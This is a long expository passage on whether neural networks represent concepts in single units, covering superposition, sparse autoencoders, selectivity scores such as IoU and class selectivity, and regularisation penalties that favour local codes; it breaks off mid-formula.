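# Localised concepts in neural networks: regularisation, tests, and explanations drawn from activations

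## Hidden units, activations and concepts

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements called units. To recognise buses, a network has to detect things like wheels and windows. It might have one unit that responds to wheels and another that responds to windows, which researchers call a localised, or local, code. Or it might use a distributed code, in which many units together represent wheels and each of those units also helps to represent windows and many other things.

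The difference between local and distributed codes matters to anyone who wants to know why a network gave a particular answer. If a unit signals only wheels, a person can label it, watch when it becomes active, and reason with the label. This doesn't work for a unit that plays a small part in hundreds of concepts. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about which code networks use or ought to use, and some have tried to encourage local codes by changing how they train networks.

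### A classifier with two hidden units

A small network might sort photographs into bicycles, houses, buses and trees. Its input layer holds the brightness of each pixel, and its output layer holds a score for each of the four labels. The network picks the label with the highest score. The layer between them is called hidden because neither the data nor the user fixes what its units stand for. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) observed in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and must use the coding that the outside world supplies.

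This hidden layer has two units. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is called ReLU. The result is the unit's activation, a single number that varies from photograph to photograph. A real classifier would need many more layers to detect wheels from pixels, but nothing below depends on them. In image networks, "unit" often means a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. In language models, it usually means a hidden neuron in one of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each word or word-piece separately.

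Training sets the weights by lowering the training loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. This loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 if it is 0.9, and it has no term for the hidden units. The training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches of photographs many thousands of times.

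Two concepts, "wheel" and "window", are enough to tell the four labels apart. A concept here is a property of inputs that a person can name and recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, uses the word more broadly, for any reusable piece of information, even if people have no name for it. The narrower sense suits methods whose final output is a description for people to read.

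The two hidden units can store the two concepts in either of these ways:

| Photograph | Wheel | Window | Local code (unit 1, unit 2) | Distributed code (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | yes | no | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| House | no | yes | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Bus | yes | yes | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Tree | no | no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the local code, unit 1 is the wheel unit and unit 2 is the window unit. In the distributed code, a wheel adds 2 to unit 1 and 1 to unit 2, a window adds 1 and 2, and a bus, which has both, gets the sum. The photographs that activate unit 1 therefore include bicycles, houses and buses. The size of the activation does not help much in identifying the concept, since a 1 in unit 1 could come from a fully visible window or a half-hidden wheel. Telling them apart requires both activations, which are (1, 2) for the window and (1, 0.5) for the wheel.

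The distributed code still contains all the information. If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations, then in the distributed code (2h₁ − h₂)/3 equals 1 when the photograph has a wheel and 0 when it has none, regardless of windows, and (2h₂ − h₁)/3 does the same for windows. The output layer can therefore work equally well from either code. It can compute the bus score as h₁ + h₂ − 1 from the local code and as (h₁ + h₂)/3 − 1 from the distributed code. Both formulas give 1 for a bus, 0 for a bicycle or a house, and −1 for a tree. The other three scores adjust in the same way, so the two networks have identical answers and identical loss.

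The task alone therefore cannot determine which code a network learns. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found much the same in small trained networks. They made units respond more cleanly to single concepts, without increasing the loss, by changing only which local minimum the training found (a setting of the weights that no small change improves).

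### What a penalty adds

If the loss is indifferent between two codes, a designer can make it care. Regularisation does this, most often by adding a term:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is a quantity the designer wants to keep small, and λ sets how much it counts. In this example, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. To compare the codes fairly, we scale down the distributed code until a wheel produces a vector of length 1, as it does in the local code. The bicycle's activations become (0.89, 0.45), which add up to 1.34, against 1 for the local code. With a task loss of 0.20 in both networks and λ at 0.1, the total is about 0.33 for the distributed code and 0.30 for the local one. Training works to lower the total, so the penalty now favours the local code.

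A network can lower this penalty without localising anything, by dividing all its activations by a hundred and multiplying the outgoing weights by a hundred. The penalty is therefore effective only if something else limits the size of the weights. It also depends on λ. If λ is tiny, the penalty has little effect, and if λ is huge, the loss is lowest when the hidden layer stays at zero and passes no information to the output layer. Other forms of regularisation constrain the training procedure and leave the loss formula unchanged. Dropout, for instance, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

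### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. It is debatable whether the distributed classifier's units count as polysemantic, because wheels and windows so often appear on the same vehicle. The best-known real case is clearer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a unit in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

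The most influential explanation for why a network would mix cats with cars is the superposition hypothesis, that networks store more concepts than they have units by giving the concepts overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations. The wheel-and-window code is not an example, because two units have room for two concepts. They would not have room for a third, such as "chimney", without overlap.

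If hidden activations may be negative, the three concepts can point in directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. To read off a concept, the next layer projects the activation vector onto that concept's direction and replaces a negative result with zero. A photograph that contains only a window gives a window reading of 1. Its wheel reading is the cosine of 120 degrees, −0.5, which becomes 0. Each concept is therefore read correctly when it occurs alone. A wheel and a window together give readings of 0.5 each, where both should be 1. This error, called interference, matters little as long as concepts seldom occur together.

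*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. Its networks compressed a list of artificial features, x, into a shorter list, Wx, then rebuilt the original as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a table of weights and b a list of biases. When there were five features and two dimensions, and the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones by letting them overlap. It never did this without the ReLU, however rare the features were.

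That demonstration was in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far it carries over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic units do not prove superposition because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can also arise in a network that has enough units for every feature. The two-unit classifier is a small example, since its units mix concepts even though it has enough units to represent each concept separately.

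A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing with a separate network. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes it as a two-layer network with a regulariser that promotes sparsity in its hidden layer, so that few units are active at once. It takes in the activations of one layer of the network under study, rewrites them as a long list of "features" that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Its loss has the form given above, with the rebuilding error as the task loss and, in the simplest version, the sum of the feature activations as the penalty. An SAE with room for two features, run on the distributed classifier, would do best with one feature along (2, 1) and another along (1, 2). Wheel and window would each have a unit again, but in the SAE rather than the classifier. The features found also depend partly on how the SAE is set up.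 With room for a third, it might well add a "bus" feature, because a single feature along (3, 3) rebuilds the bus at a slightly lower penalty than two features do.

### From connectionism to learned features

The argument about codes predates this vocabulary and began among connectionists, the psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind with networks of simple units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) granted that a local code is easy to understand and build, but argued that a distributed code uses the abilities of such a network more efficiently. They counted automatic generalisation among its advantages. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas overlaps with its pattern for chimpanzees, its predictions about gorillas change too. With one unit per animal, the gorilla unit's connections stay the same,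 so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalisation. They conceded that a single unit gives the theorist a "handle" to which a name can attach.

In the same year Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected both extremes as accounts of the brain. With one neuron per concept, the brain would run out of neurons, because every memory of one's grandmother, at each age and in each outfit, would need its own. Feldman favoured a compact code, closer to the local end. He also disputed the argument that the two codes are the same code seen along different axes. That is nearly true for the wheel-and-window classifier, as the conversion formulas show, but Feldman answered that the linear algebra fails when units have thresholds, and that no single change of axes would work unless the concepts were independent and therefore few. Elhage and colleagues make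 a related point about modern networks. A function like ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own axes special. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single unit stands for, though there may be no clear answer.

By the end of the 1990s distributed models dominated, and Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, issued a "localist manifesto" against them. Page still allowed a localist model to contain distributed codes. *Localist models are compatible with information measures* (Page, 2017) restated the definition, which requires, for each familiar item, at least one unit that responds more to that item than to anything else. Such a unit may also respond to similar items, as when a great-aunt unit responds quite strongly to a grandmother who looks like her.

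Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, replied that modellers should let learning determine the code. In their example, a network that Hinton had trained on family trees, units for nationality or generation developed in some runs, but more often the meaningful features were represented by combinations of units. They suspected that the kind of code depends on the task, and that codes are more local when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces, though they admitted that nobody had documented this well. Page accepted that backpropagation, the standard training method, does not naturally produce local hidden units, so neither side expected ordinary training to produce them reliably. Penalties are a compromise between the two positions, since learning still determines the code but the designer changes what learning favours.

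The question came back with deep image networks, whose units people could inspect one at a time. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, highlight Network Dissection, a method that compares the regions where a channel is active with the regions that people have labelled as, for example, "head". Such studies found many units that people could interpret. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions a case much like the example above, in which a circuit builds a car detector from windows, car bodies and wheels. Language models looked far less promising. Researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, but only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

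After 2022 most of the field therefore moved from units to learned features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, attribute the move to observations that single neurons fired on unrelated inputs, that representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and that facts seemed to be spread across many neurons. In 2023 a team at the AI company Anthropic used an SAE to rewrite a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 features, and a human evaluator, scoring blind, rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024 SAEs worked on models with billions of parameters. Opinion has since begun to shift back towards neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a language model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

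Nobody can write out a table of activations by hand for a real network, the way one can for the bicycle and the bus. We therefore need to ask how training can bring a concept into a single unit, how to check that it has, and what people can then explain about the network's answers that they couldn't before.

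## What it means for one unit to represent one concept

In the two-unit classifier with the local code, nobody would dispute that unit 1 represents wheels. Researchers do dispute such statements about real networks, partly because they mean different things by them. Someone who calls a unit a wheel unit may be making any of four claims:

- The unit fires whenever the photograph contains a wheel.
- The unit fires only when the photograph contains a wheel.
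- No other unit carries information about wheels.
- The network uses the unit as a wheel signal, so that changing the unit's activation changes the answer much as adding or removing a wheel would.

A unit fires if its activation is above a threshold, which the researcher has to choose. Saying that a unit represents wheels can mean that it fires whenever there is a wheel, or that it fires only when there is a wheel. A unit can meet one of these conditions without being much use as a wheel detector. For example, a unit that fires on every photograph meets the first, but it also fires on photographs without wheels. If a unit fires on one bicycle and nothing else, it meets the second but misses the wheels in every other photograph.

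### Scores for a unit's activity

Recall measures how far a unit fires whenever the concept is present, and precision measures how far it fires only then:

recall = (inputs with the concept that make the unit fire) / (all inputs with the concept)

precision = (inputs with the concept that make the unit fire) / (all inputs that make the unit fire)

Both depend on the threshold. Raising it can only lower recall, and usually raises precision.

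The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues use a much stricter test. For them a unit is localist for class A if every member of A activates it more than anything outside A does:

gap = (lowest activation on A) − (highest activation outside A) > 0

When a gap separates a unit's activations for one class from its activations for everything else, any threshold inside the gap gives a precision and a recall of 1. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks to sort strings of 500 bits into ten classes, and found that usually up to 10% of the hidden units separated a class completely. Some were "selectively off", with a lower activation for every member of the class than for anything else. One network, trained with heavy dropout, had 125 localist units for its ten classes, so a unit can pass this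 test without being the only one that separates its class.

Whether a unit passes a test also depends on which inputs the researcher tries. Gale and colleagues describe a neuron in a human brain that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown about 100 images, and by a later estimate 50 to 150 others would also have activated the neuron.

Most units in large networks fail the strict test, so researchers have turned to graded scores. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, use the class selectivity index, which they also add to the training loss to raise or lower selectivity:

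index = (μ_top − μ_rest) / (μ_top + μ_rest)

Here μ_top is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean for all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same mean and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

Another graded score is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of inputs that both have the concept and make the unit fire by the number that have the concept, make the unit fire, or both.

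These scores can differ widely. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 belong to class A, and a unit that outputs either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 for 90 of the 100 and for 5% of the other 9,900, which gives 495 false positives.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 90 / (90 + 495) | 0.15 |
| Class selectivity index | (0.90 − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.05) | 0.89 |
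| Intersection over union | 90 / (100 + 495) | 0.15 |
| Strict localist gap | 0 − 1 | −1 |

When this unit fires, the odds are more than five to one that the photograph shows something other than A, despite the unit's index of 0.89. The index is high because it compares rates and does not depend on how rare A is. For a unit that outputs only 0 or 1, it equals 2p − 1, where p is the precision the unit would have if A made up half of the photographs. With 5,000 photographs of A, this unit would have a precision of 0.95.

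*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports the same thing in AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 on the 100 images that activated it most. Another unit had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

High precision can also mislead if the threshold is very high. Of the 60 images that most activated one AlexNet unit, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. But the data contained 1,241 Monarch images, so recall at that threshold was only 0.05, and 72 Monarch images did not activate the unit at all. No unit that Gale and colleagues examined passed the strict localist test. The closest was a unit that 8% of the Monarch images activated more strongly than any non-Monarch image did.

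The class selectivity index is also limited because a unit's concept need not be one of the network's classes. Suppose bicycles, houses, buses and trees are equally common among the two-unit classifier's inputs. The wheel unit is a perfect wheel detector, but its index is only 0.5, because bicycles also activate it and its mean activation is 1 for buses and 1/3 for the rest. In the distributed code, unit 1 is a mixture, and its index is also 0.5, with a mean of 3 for buses and 1 for the rest.

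Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, avoid this problem by comparing channels with labelled concepts directly. They use images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, many of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel they set the threshold so that the activation exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in all the images. They then enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image and calculate

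IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where M is the region in which the channel fires, L is the region with the concept's label, and the sums run over the images. If the IoU is above 0.04, they call the channel a detector for the concept. A channel can pass for several concepts, in which case they keep the label with the highest score.

That is a lenient standard. Gale and colleagues checked channels that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors in two other image networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each channel, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most were not in a bus class, though some may have had a bus in the background.

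IoU itself has an advantage over precision or recall alone, which is that it falls if a label is either too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that fires on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect precision, since everything that makes the unit fire is an animal. The label "dog" has perfect recall, since every dog makes it fire. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1, against 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names precision and recall the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

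They then tested 18 scores by deleting half of a correct concept's labels at random, or by adding as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five reliably did: IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. The plain difference between the two means, the numerator of the selectivity index, failed. In the worked example, removing the label from half of the photographs in A lowers the index only from 0.895 to 0.886, because adding those photographs to the 9,900 others changes that group's mean only slightly. The IoU drops by half, from 0.15 to 0.08.

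### What recorded activations leave open

Scoring units one at a time cannot show that only one unit carries a concept. In the distributed code, neither unit is a wheel detector, but the two together identify wheels perfectly. A researcher would have to show that no combination of the remaining units reveals the concept.

Recorded activations are at least the right kind of evidence for that, but they cannot settle whether the network uses the unit. Suppose someone adds a third unit to the classifier, an exact copy of the wheel unit, and sets all its outgoing weights to zero. The copy fires on every wheel and on nothing else, but it has no effect on any answer. Any score calculated from activations and labels must be the same for both units because their activations are the same. To distinguish them, one must examine the weights or change the activations and observe the output, as in ablation,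 which sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average.

Real models also have components whose effects are hard to predict from the inputs that activate them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 language models. They took the words that each feature's outgoing weights favour, and tested whether those words activated the feature (the input score) and whether boosting the feature made the model more likely to produce them (the output score). One feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features with high scores on both were rare.

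The model still responds to the "primary" feature. When Arad and colleagues boosted it strongly, the model produced "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". This effect fits the feature's label, but their output score misses it because it only counts words like "primary" itself. They studied SAE features rather than neurons, but with any unit, one has to say what using a concept would look like before testing whether the network uses the unit that way.

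### What counts as one concept

Every score above needs a label, and the choice of label can decide the result. Cammarata describes small image networks in which one neuron responds to many kinds of car, and larger ones in which separate neurons respond to specific kinds. If the small network's neuron fires on all cars and nothing else, its precision is 1 for the label "car" but 0.05 for "taxi", assuming taxis are one of twenty equally common kinds. The low score is a poor reason to call the neuron polysemantic, but cars count as one concept only because people have a word and a use for them. Similarly, a unit that fires on both green and blue has one concept for speakers of a language with a single word for the two colours, and two concepts for speakers of English.

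Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the label. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. Tests with labelled examples determine only the extension. Räz suggests that a network may represent what a person calls a plane as "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". The two descriptions pick out the same things as long as every such tube in the data is a plane. If the label is chosen from a fixed list, the right one may also be missing from that list.

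Allowing any description at all doesn't help either. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". With the label "iy", its precision is below 1. The label "'iy' or 'do it yourself'" fixes that, but a long enough list of alternatives would do the same for any unit, including the one for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because the scores measure how well a description fits, they can't determine whether it describes one thing or several.

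Cammarata looks at why the inputs share a neuron. On this account, a neuron that responds to one input comes to respond to related inputs, and then to inputs related to those. Each step is reasonable, since "iy" and "diy" share letters, and "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning. This makes the neuron easier to understand than superposition would, but a chain of reasonable steps can still connect inputs that have nothing in common, so someone who sees the neuron fire can't conclude that the text contains "iy".

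The concept a neuron appears to represent also depends on the activation threshold. One neuron fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, so at a lower threshold it appears to represent a broader concept, or several. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat", which Cammarata's tool had missed because it examined only the preceding text.

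Negative activations raise a different problem, because a neuron may have one role when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. ReLU rules out negative activations, but many newer language models use functions that allow them. The selectivity index can then be undefined, since class means of 0.9 and −0.9 make its denominator zero. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, treat the two extremes separately, and Cammarata counts such "poles" rather than whole neurons. This is sensible for labelling, because a label can state the sign. But a neuron with two clean poles is not equivalent to two monosemantic neurons, because both poles act through the same outgoing weights and so change the next layer's input in opposite directions.

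Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron is monosemantic can depend on what one considers a single concept. They therefore group its activations mainly by their function in the network, and treat similarity between the input texts as secondary. To identify that function, they trace what drives the neuron and what later uses its output. They still find that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

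Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by the topics of those texts, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate it did not include the name.

Grouping by job gives a better account of what that neuron is for. It also requires studying a unit's effects before counting its concepts. Someone who mainly wants to reason from labels may need only a short description, fixed before the test, that has high precision and recall on new inputs at a stated threshold.

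### Freiesleben's case against units

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that networks probably learn some human concepts but do not represent them in single units. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. He says part of a model represents a concept if instances of the concept activate that part, and if removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. This definition allows other parts of the model to carry the same concept.

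He begins with activation maximisation, the evidence that made the idea popular. This method searches for an artificial input that activates a unit as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures vary with the starting point of the search, people tend to see familiar objects in them, and they don't show what the unit does for the network. Gale and colleagues found support for these doubts when they showed volunteers such pictures for units in AlexNet. In the two hidden layers they tested, at least 80% of viewers saw a common object for fewer than 5% of the units, compared with 59% of the output units. But if the method is unreliable, its failure to produce recognisable objects is also weak evidence that hidden units don't represent single concepts. Cammarata partly blames poor tools for the impression that the late layers of an early image network were incoherent.

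Freiesleben then notes that in Network Dissection the best example units have an IoU of only about 0.30, the cut-off of 0.04 is very low, and only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit in ResNet, the network with the most interpretable units. Bau and colleagues defended the cut-off by saying that other values leave the ranking of networks unchanged. This justifies comparing networks, but not calling a particular channel a bus detector.

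A better reply is that a low IoU can come from the threshold rather than from a poor match. The threshold makes every channel fire at 0.5% of positions, however large or small its concept is. If sky covers an eighth of all pixels, a channel that fires only on sky can have an IoU of at most about 0.04. However, the threshold can't explain why so many of the top images for the "bus detectors" lacked a bus label.

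Bau and colleagues also showed that the match between units and concepts is not random. When they replaced the 256 channels of one AlexNet layer with random mixtures of all 256, a rotation that preserves the information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Freiesleben accepts that the alignment is not random but objects that it is weak, and for image networks of that period he seems to be right.

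He also points out that most of the matched concepts have many units, up to 37 for "airplane" in ResNet. This would refute a claim of one unit per concept, but his definition does not require a concept to have only one unit. The label "airplane" may also be too coarse, since some of the 37 units might respond to particular kinds or views of airplanes. Cammarata's larger networks have car neurons specialised in this way, but nobody has shown the same for the airplane units.

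Freiesleben's argument depends mainly on the premise that removing units has little effect. He cites a follow-up to Network Dissection in which removing units lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, but he cites no test of this. One would also expect small effects if several units carried the same concept, or if units represented parts that many classes share, since a network without its wheel signal could still use windows to recognise a bus.

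Later work on language models has strengthened the reply. Arora and colleagues trace circuits of individual neurons that have a causal effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, as Freiesleben would expect, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A unit can therefore have an interpretable role in a computation even if the network can work without it.

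Finally, he argues that networks don't need selective units, since training that discourages class selectivity can leave performance intact or even improve it. He is right, as the two-unit classifier illustrates, but a network that doesn't need localised concepts may still have them. The experiments also measured class selectivity, and a perfect wheel unit scores only 0.5 on that index.

Freiesleben's evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than his own. By 2023 nobody had shown whether image classifiers generally keep human concepts in single units. He says he would be persuaded by a network in which individual units activate together with human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in the prediction. He suggests starting with training methods that enforce selectivity without sacrificing performance, but warns that this might be hard.

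## Penalties that make activity sparse or competitive

Many penalties raise the loss whenever units are active, or whenever several are active at once, without using labels to tie chosen concepts to chosen units. Which concepts end up in single units, if any, then depends on how often the concepts occur in the data and how often they occur together.

### Why a sum of activations can separate two concepts

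Suppose a photograph contains a wheel with probability p and, independently, a window with probability p. Let x₁ be 1 if there is a wheel and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ do the same for windows. The local code is h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

so that both units respond to both concepts. For the moment, activations may be negative.

| Photograph | Probability | Local code | Rotated code | Sum of squares, either code | Sum of absolute values, local | Sum of absolute values, rotated |
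|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | p(1 − p) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| House | p(1 − p) | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Bus | p² | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Tree | (1 − p)² | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on the squared activations (an L2 penalty) is the same for both codes, because a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. A penalty on the absolute values (an L1 penalty) is not. Its average for the local code is 2p. In the rotated code, every photograph with at least one of the concepts costs √2, and the probability of such a photograph is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The local code is therefore cheaper when

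2p < √2 (2p − p²), which simplifies to p < 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

If each concept appears in 10% of the photographs, the average penalty is 0.20 for the local code and 0.27 for the rotated code. If each appears in 80%, the averages are 1.60 and 1.36, so the penalty pushes the network towards mixing the concepts.

The rotated code has a smaller penalty for buses and a larger one for bicycles and houses, so which code has the lower average penalty depends on how common buses are. More generally, the rotated sum is √2 times the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, while the local sum is |x₁| + |x₂|. These formulas also apply to quantities that vary continuously and are almost never exactly zero, such as brightness. For two independent quantities spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the local code and 0.94 for the rotated code.

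In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on data generated from six independent, uniformly distributed factors. L1 penalties of various strengths failed to give each factor its own units. An L1 penalty did separate six mutually exclusive categories, for which a local code, with separate units for each category, always has the smaller L1 penalty. An L1 penalty therefore suits concepts that are usually absent, such as "wheel" or "French text", much better than quantities that every input has.

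### Units that cannot go negative

A ReLU unit can't output the −0.71 that the rotated code needs for a house. Keeping that code linear requires a bias of 0.71 on the second unit, which makes the unit active even for a tree. The average squared activity of the rotated code rises to 2p + 0.5, compared with 2p for the local code. So the L2 penalty, which made no difference before, now favours the local code at every p. The L1 penalty does too, at 2p for the local code and 1.41p + 0.71 for the rotated code.

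Whittington and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assumed independent factors with the same symmetric range, units that are linear in the factors and never negative, and a fixed total variance, so that the network cannot reduce its activity to zero. Under these conditions, average squared activity is lowest only when each unit depends on at most one factor. For example, suppose the factors e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1. A unit that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a bias of 1.4 to stay non-negative, and the square of that bias is 1.96. Two separate units with the same weights need biases of 0.8 and 0.6, whose squares add up to 1.

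A second theorem fixes the total size of the outgoing weights instead of the variance, and assumes that the next layer reconstructs the data exactly. The fixed size prevents the network from evading the activity penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the outgoing weights. In experiments with shallow linear networks, the factors separated only when non-negativity, the activity penalty and the weight penalty were all present. In deep networks whose inputs were distorted versions of the factors, only the later layers separated them.

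The published version of the second theorem was wrong because it didn't require the code to be linear. In a corrected version, Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with four units. They rotate two factors by 45 degrees and use separate units for the positive and negative halves of each rotated factor. Every unit then depends on both factors, yet the average energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code. Splitting the factors without rotating them gives the same energy, so once units can split a variable into halves, the L2 penalty again doesn't favour the local code over the rotated one. Real ReLU networks can do this, so the evidence that the penalty favours local codes in them comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

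### Which combinations the data contain

Independence is a stronger condition than necessary. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived the exact condition under which a linear, non-negative, energy-limited code gives each unit a single variable. A unit's bias must be large enough to keep its activity non-negative for every input. If two variables can reach their lowest values together, a unit that adds them needs a bias as large as the two separate biases combined, which incurs a large penalty when squared. If that combination never occurs, a smaller bias is enough and mixing can incur a lower penalty. The condition depends on the extreme combinations in the data and on the correlations between variables, but not on λ, the strength of the weight penalty relative to the activity penalty. In one of their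 tests, removing a single data point changed the best code from local to mixed.

The two-unit classifier shows how this can happen. With bicycles, houses, buses and trees in the data, every combination of wheel and window occurs, and the local code is optimal. If the trees are removed and the other three are equally common, a unit that computes wheel + window − 1 is never negative and fires only on buses, so its average squared activation is 1/3. Two separate units that carry wheel and window at the same strength have average squared activations that sum to at least 2/3, even if they signal the absence of wheels and windows instead. The code with the lowest penalty therefore includes some mixing, though one could also say that the mixed unit represents a concept of its own, "bus".

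Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. They trained a network to report which region of an image contained a single bright pixel and where in that region the pixel lay. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, the network represented region and position in separate hidden units. Leaving out extreme combinations of region and position mixed the two representations, but leaving out the combinations along the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more drastically.

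The theory assumes that the network reproduces its variables perfectly. In an example with four combinations, one of which had a probability of 0.01, a network with a weak penalty on errors failed to reproduce the rare combination and mixed the variables. In real data, two concepts that are independent in principle may therefore still share units if the combination that would separate them hardly ever occurs.

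Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, extend the exact conditions to inputs that are arbitrary linear mixtures of the variables. If two variables affect the input in similar ways, the penalty on weights makes their codes more similar. This can mix variables that would otherwise separate, and occasionally it separates variables that would otherwise mix.

### Penalising units that are active together

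Another kind of penalty targets joint activity directly. Aljundi, Rohrbach and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Selfless Sequential Learning*, took the idea from lateral inhibition in the brain, where an active neuron suppresses its weaker neighbours. For M inputs, the simplest version of their penalty is

R = (1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢ(m) hⱼ(m)

where hᵢ(m) is the activation of unit i on input m. A unit that is active alone adds nothing. Two units that are active together add the product of their activations, so a strongly active unit puts strong pressure on all the others.

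In the local code for wheels and windows, the product of the two activations is 0 for a bicycle or a house and 1 for a bus. In the distributed code from the first example, scaled so that a wheel has length 1, the product is 0.4 for a bicycle or a house and 1.8 for a bus. The penalty favours the local code, but buses keep it above zero. With a third unit, the network could bring the penalty to zero by giving buses their own unit. The wheel unit would then fire only on bicycles, and its recall for wheels would drop to a half if buses were as common as bicycles. Strong inhibition therefore pushes a network towards one unit per combination and away from units for parts that several classes share.

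Aljundi and colleagues considered the full penalty too harsh for complex tasks, and weakened it in two ways:

R = (1/M) Σᵢ≠ⱼ exp(−(αᵢ + αⱼ)) exp(−(i − j)²/2σ²) Σₘ hᵢ(m) hⱼ(m)

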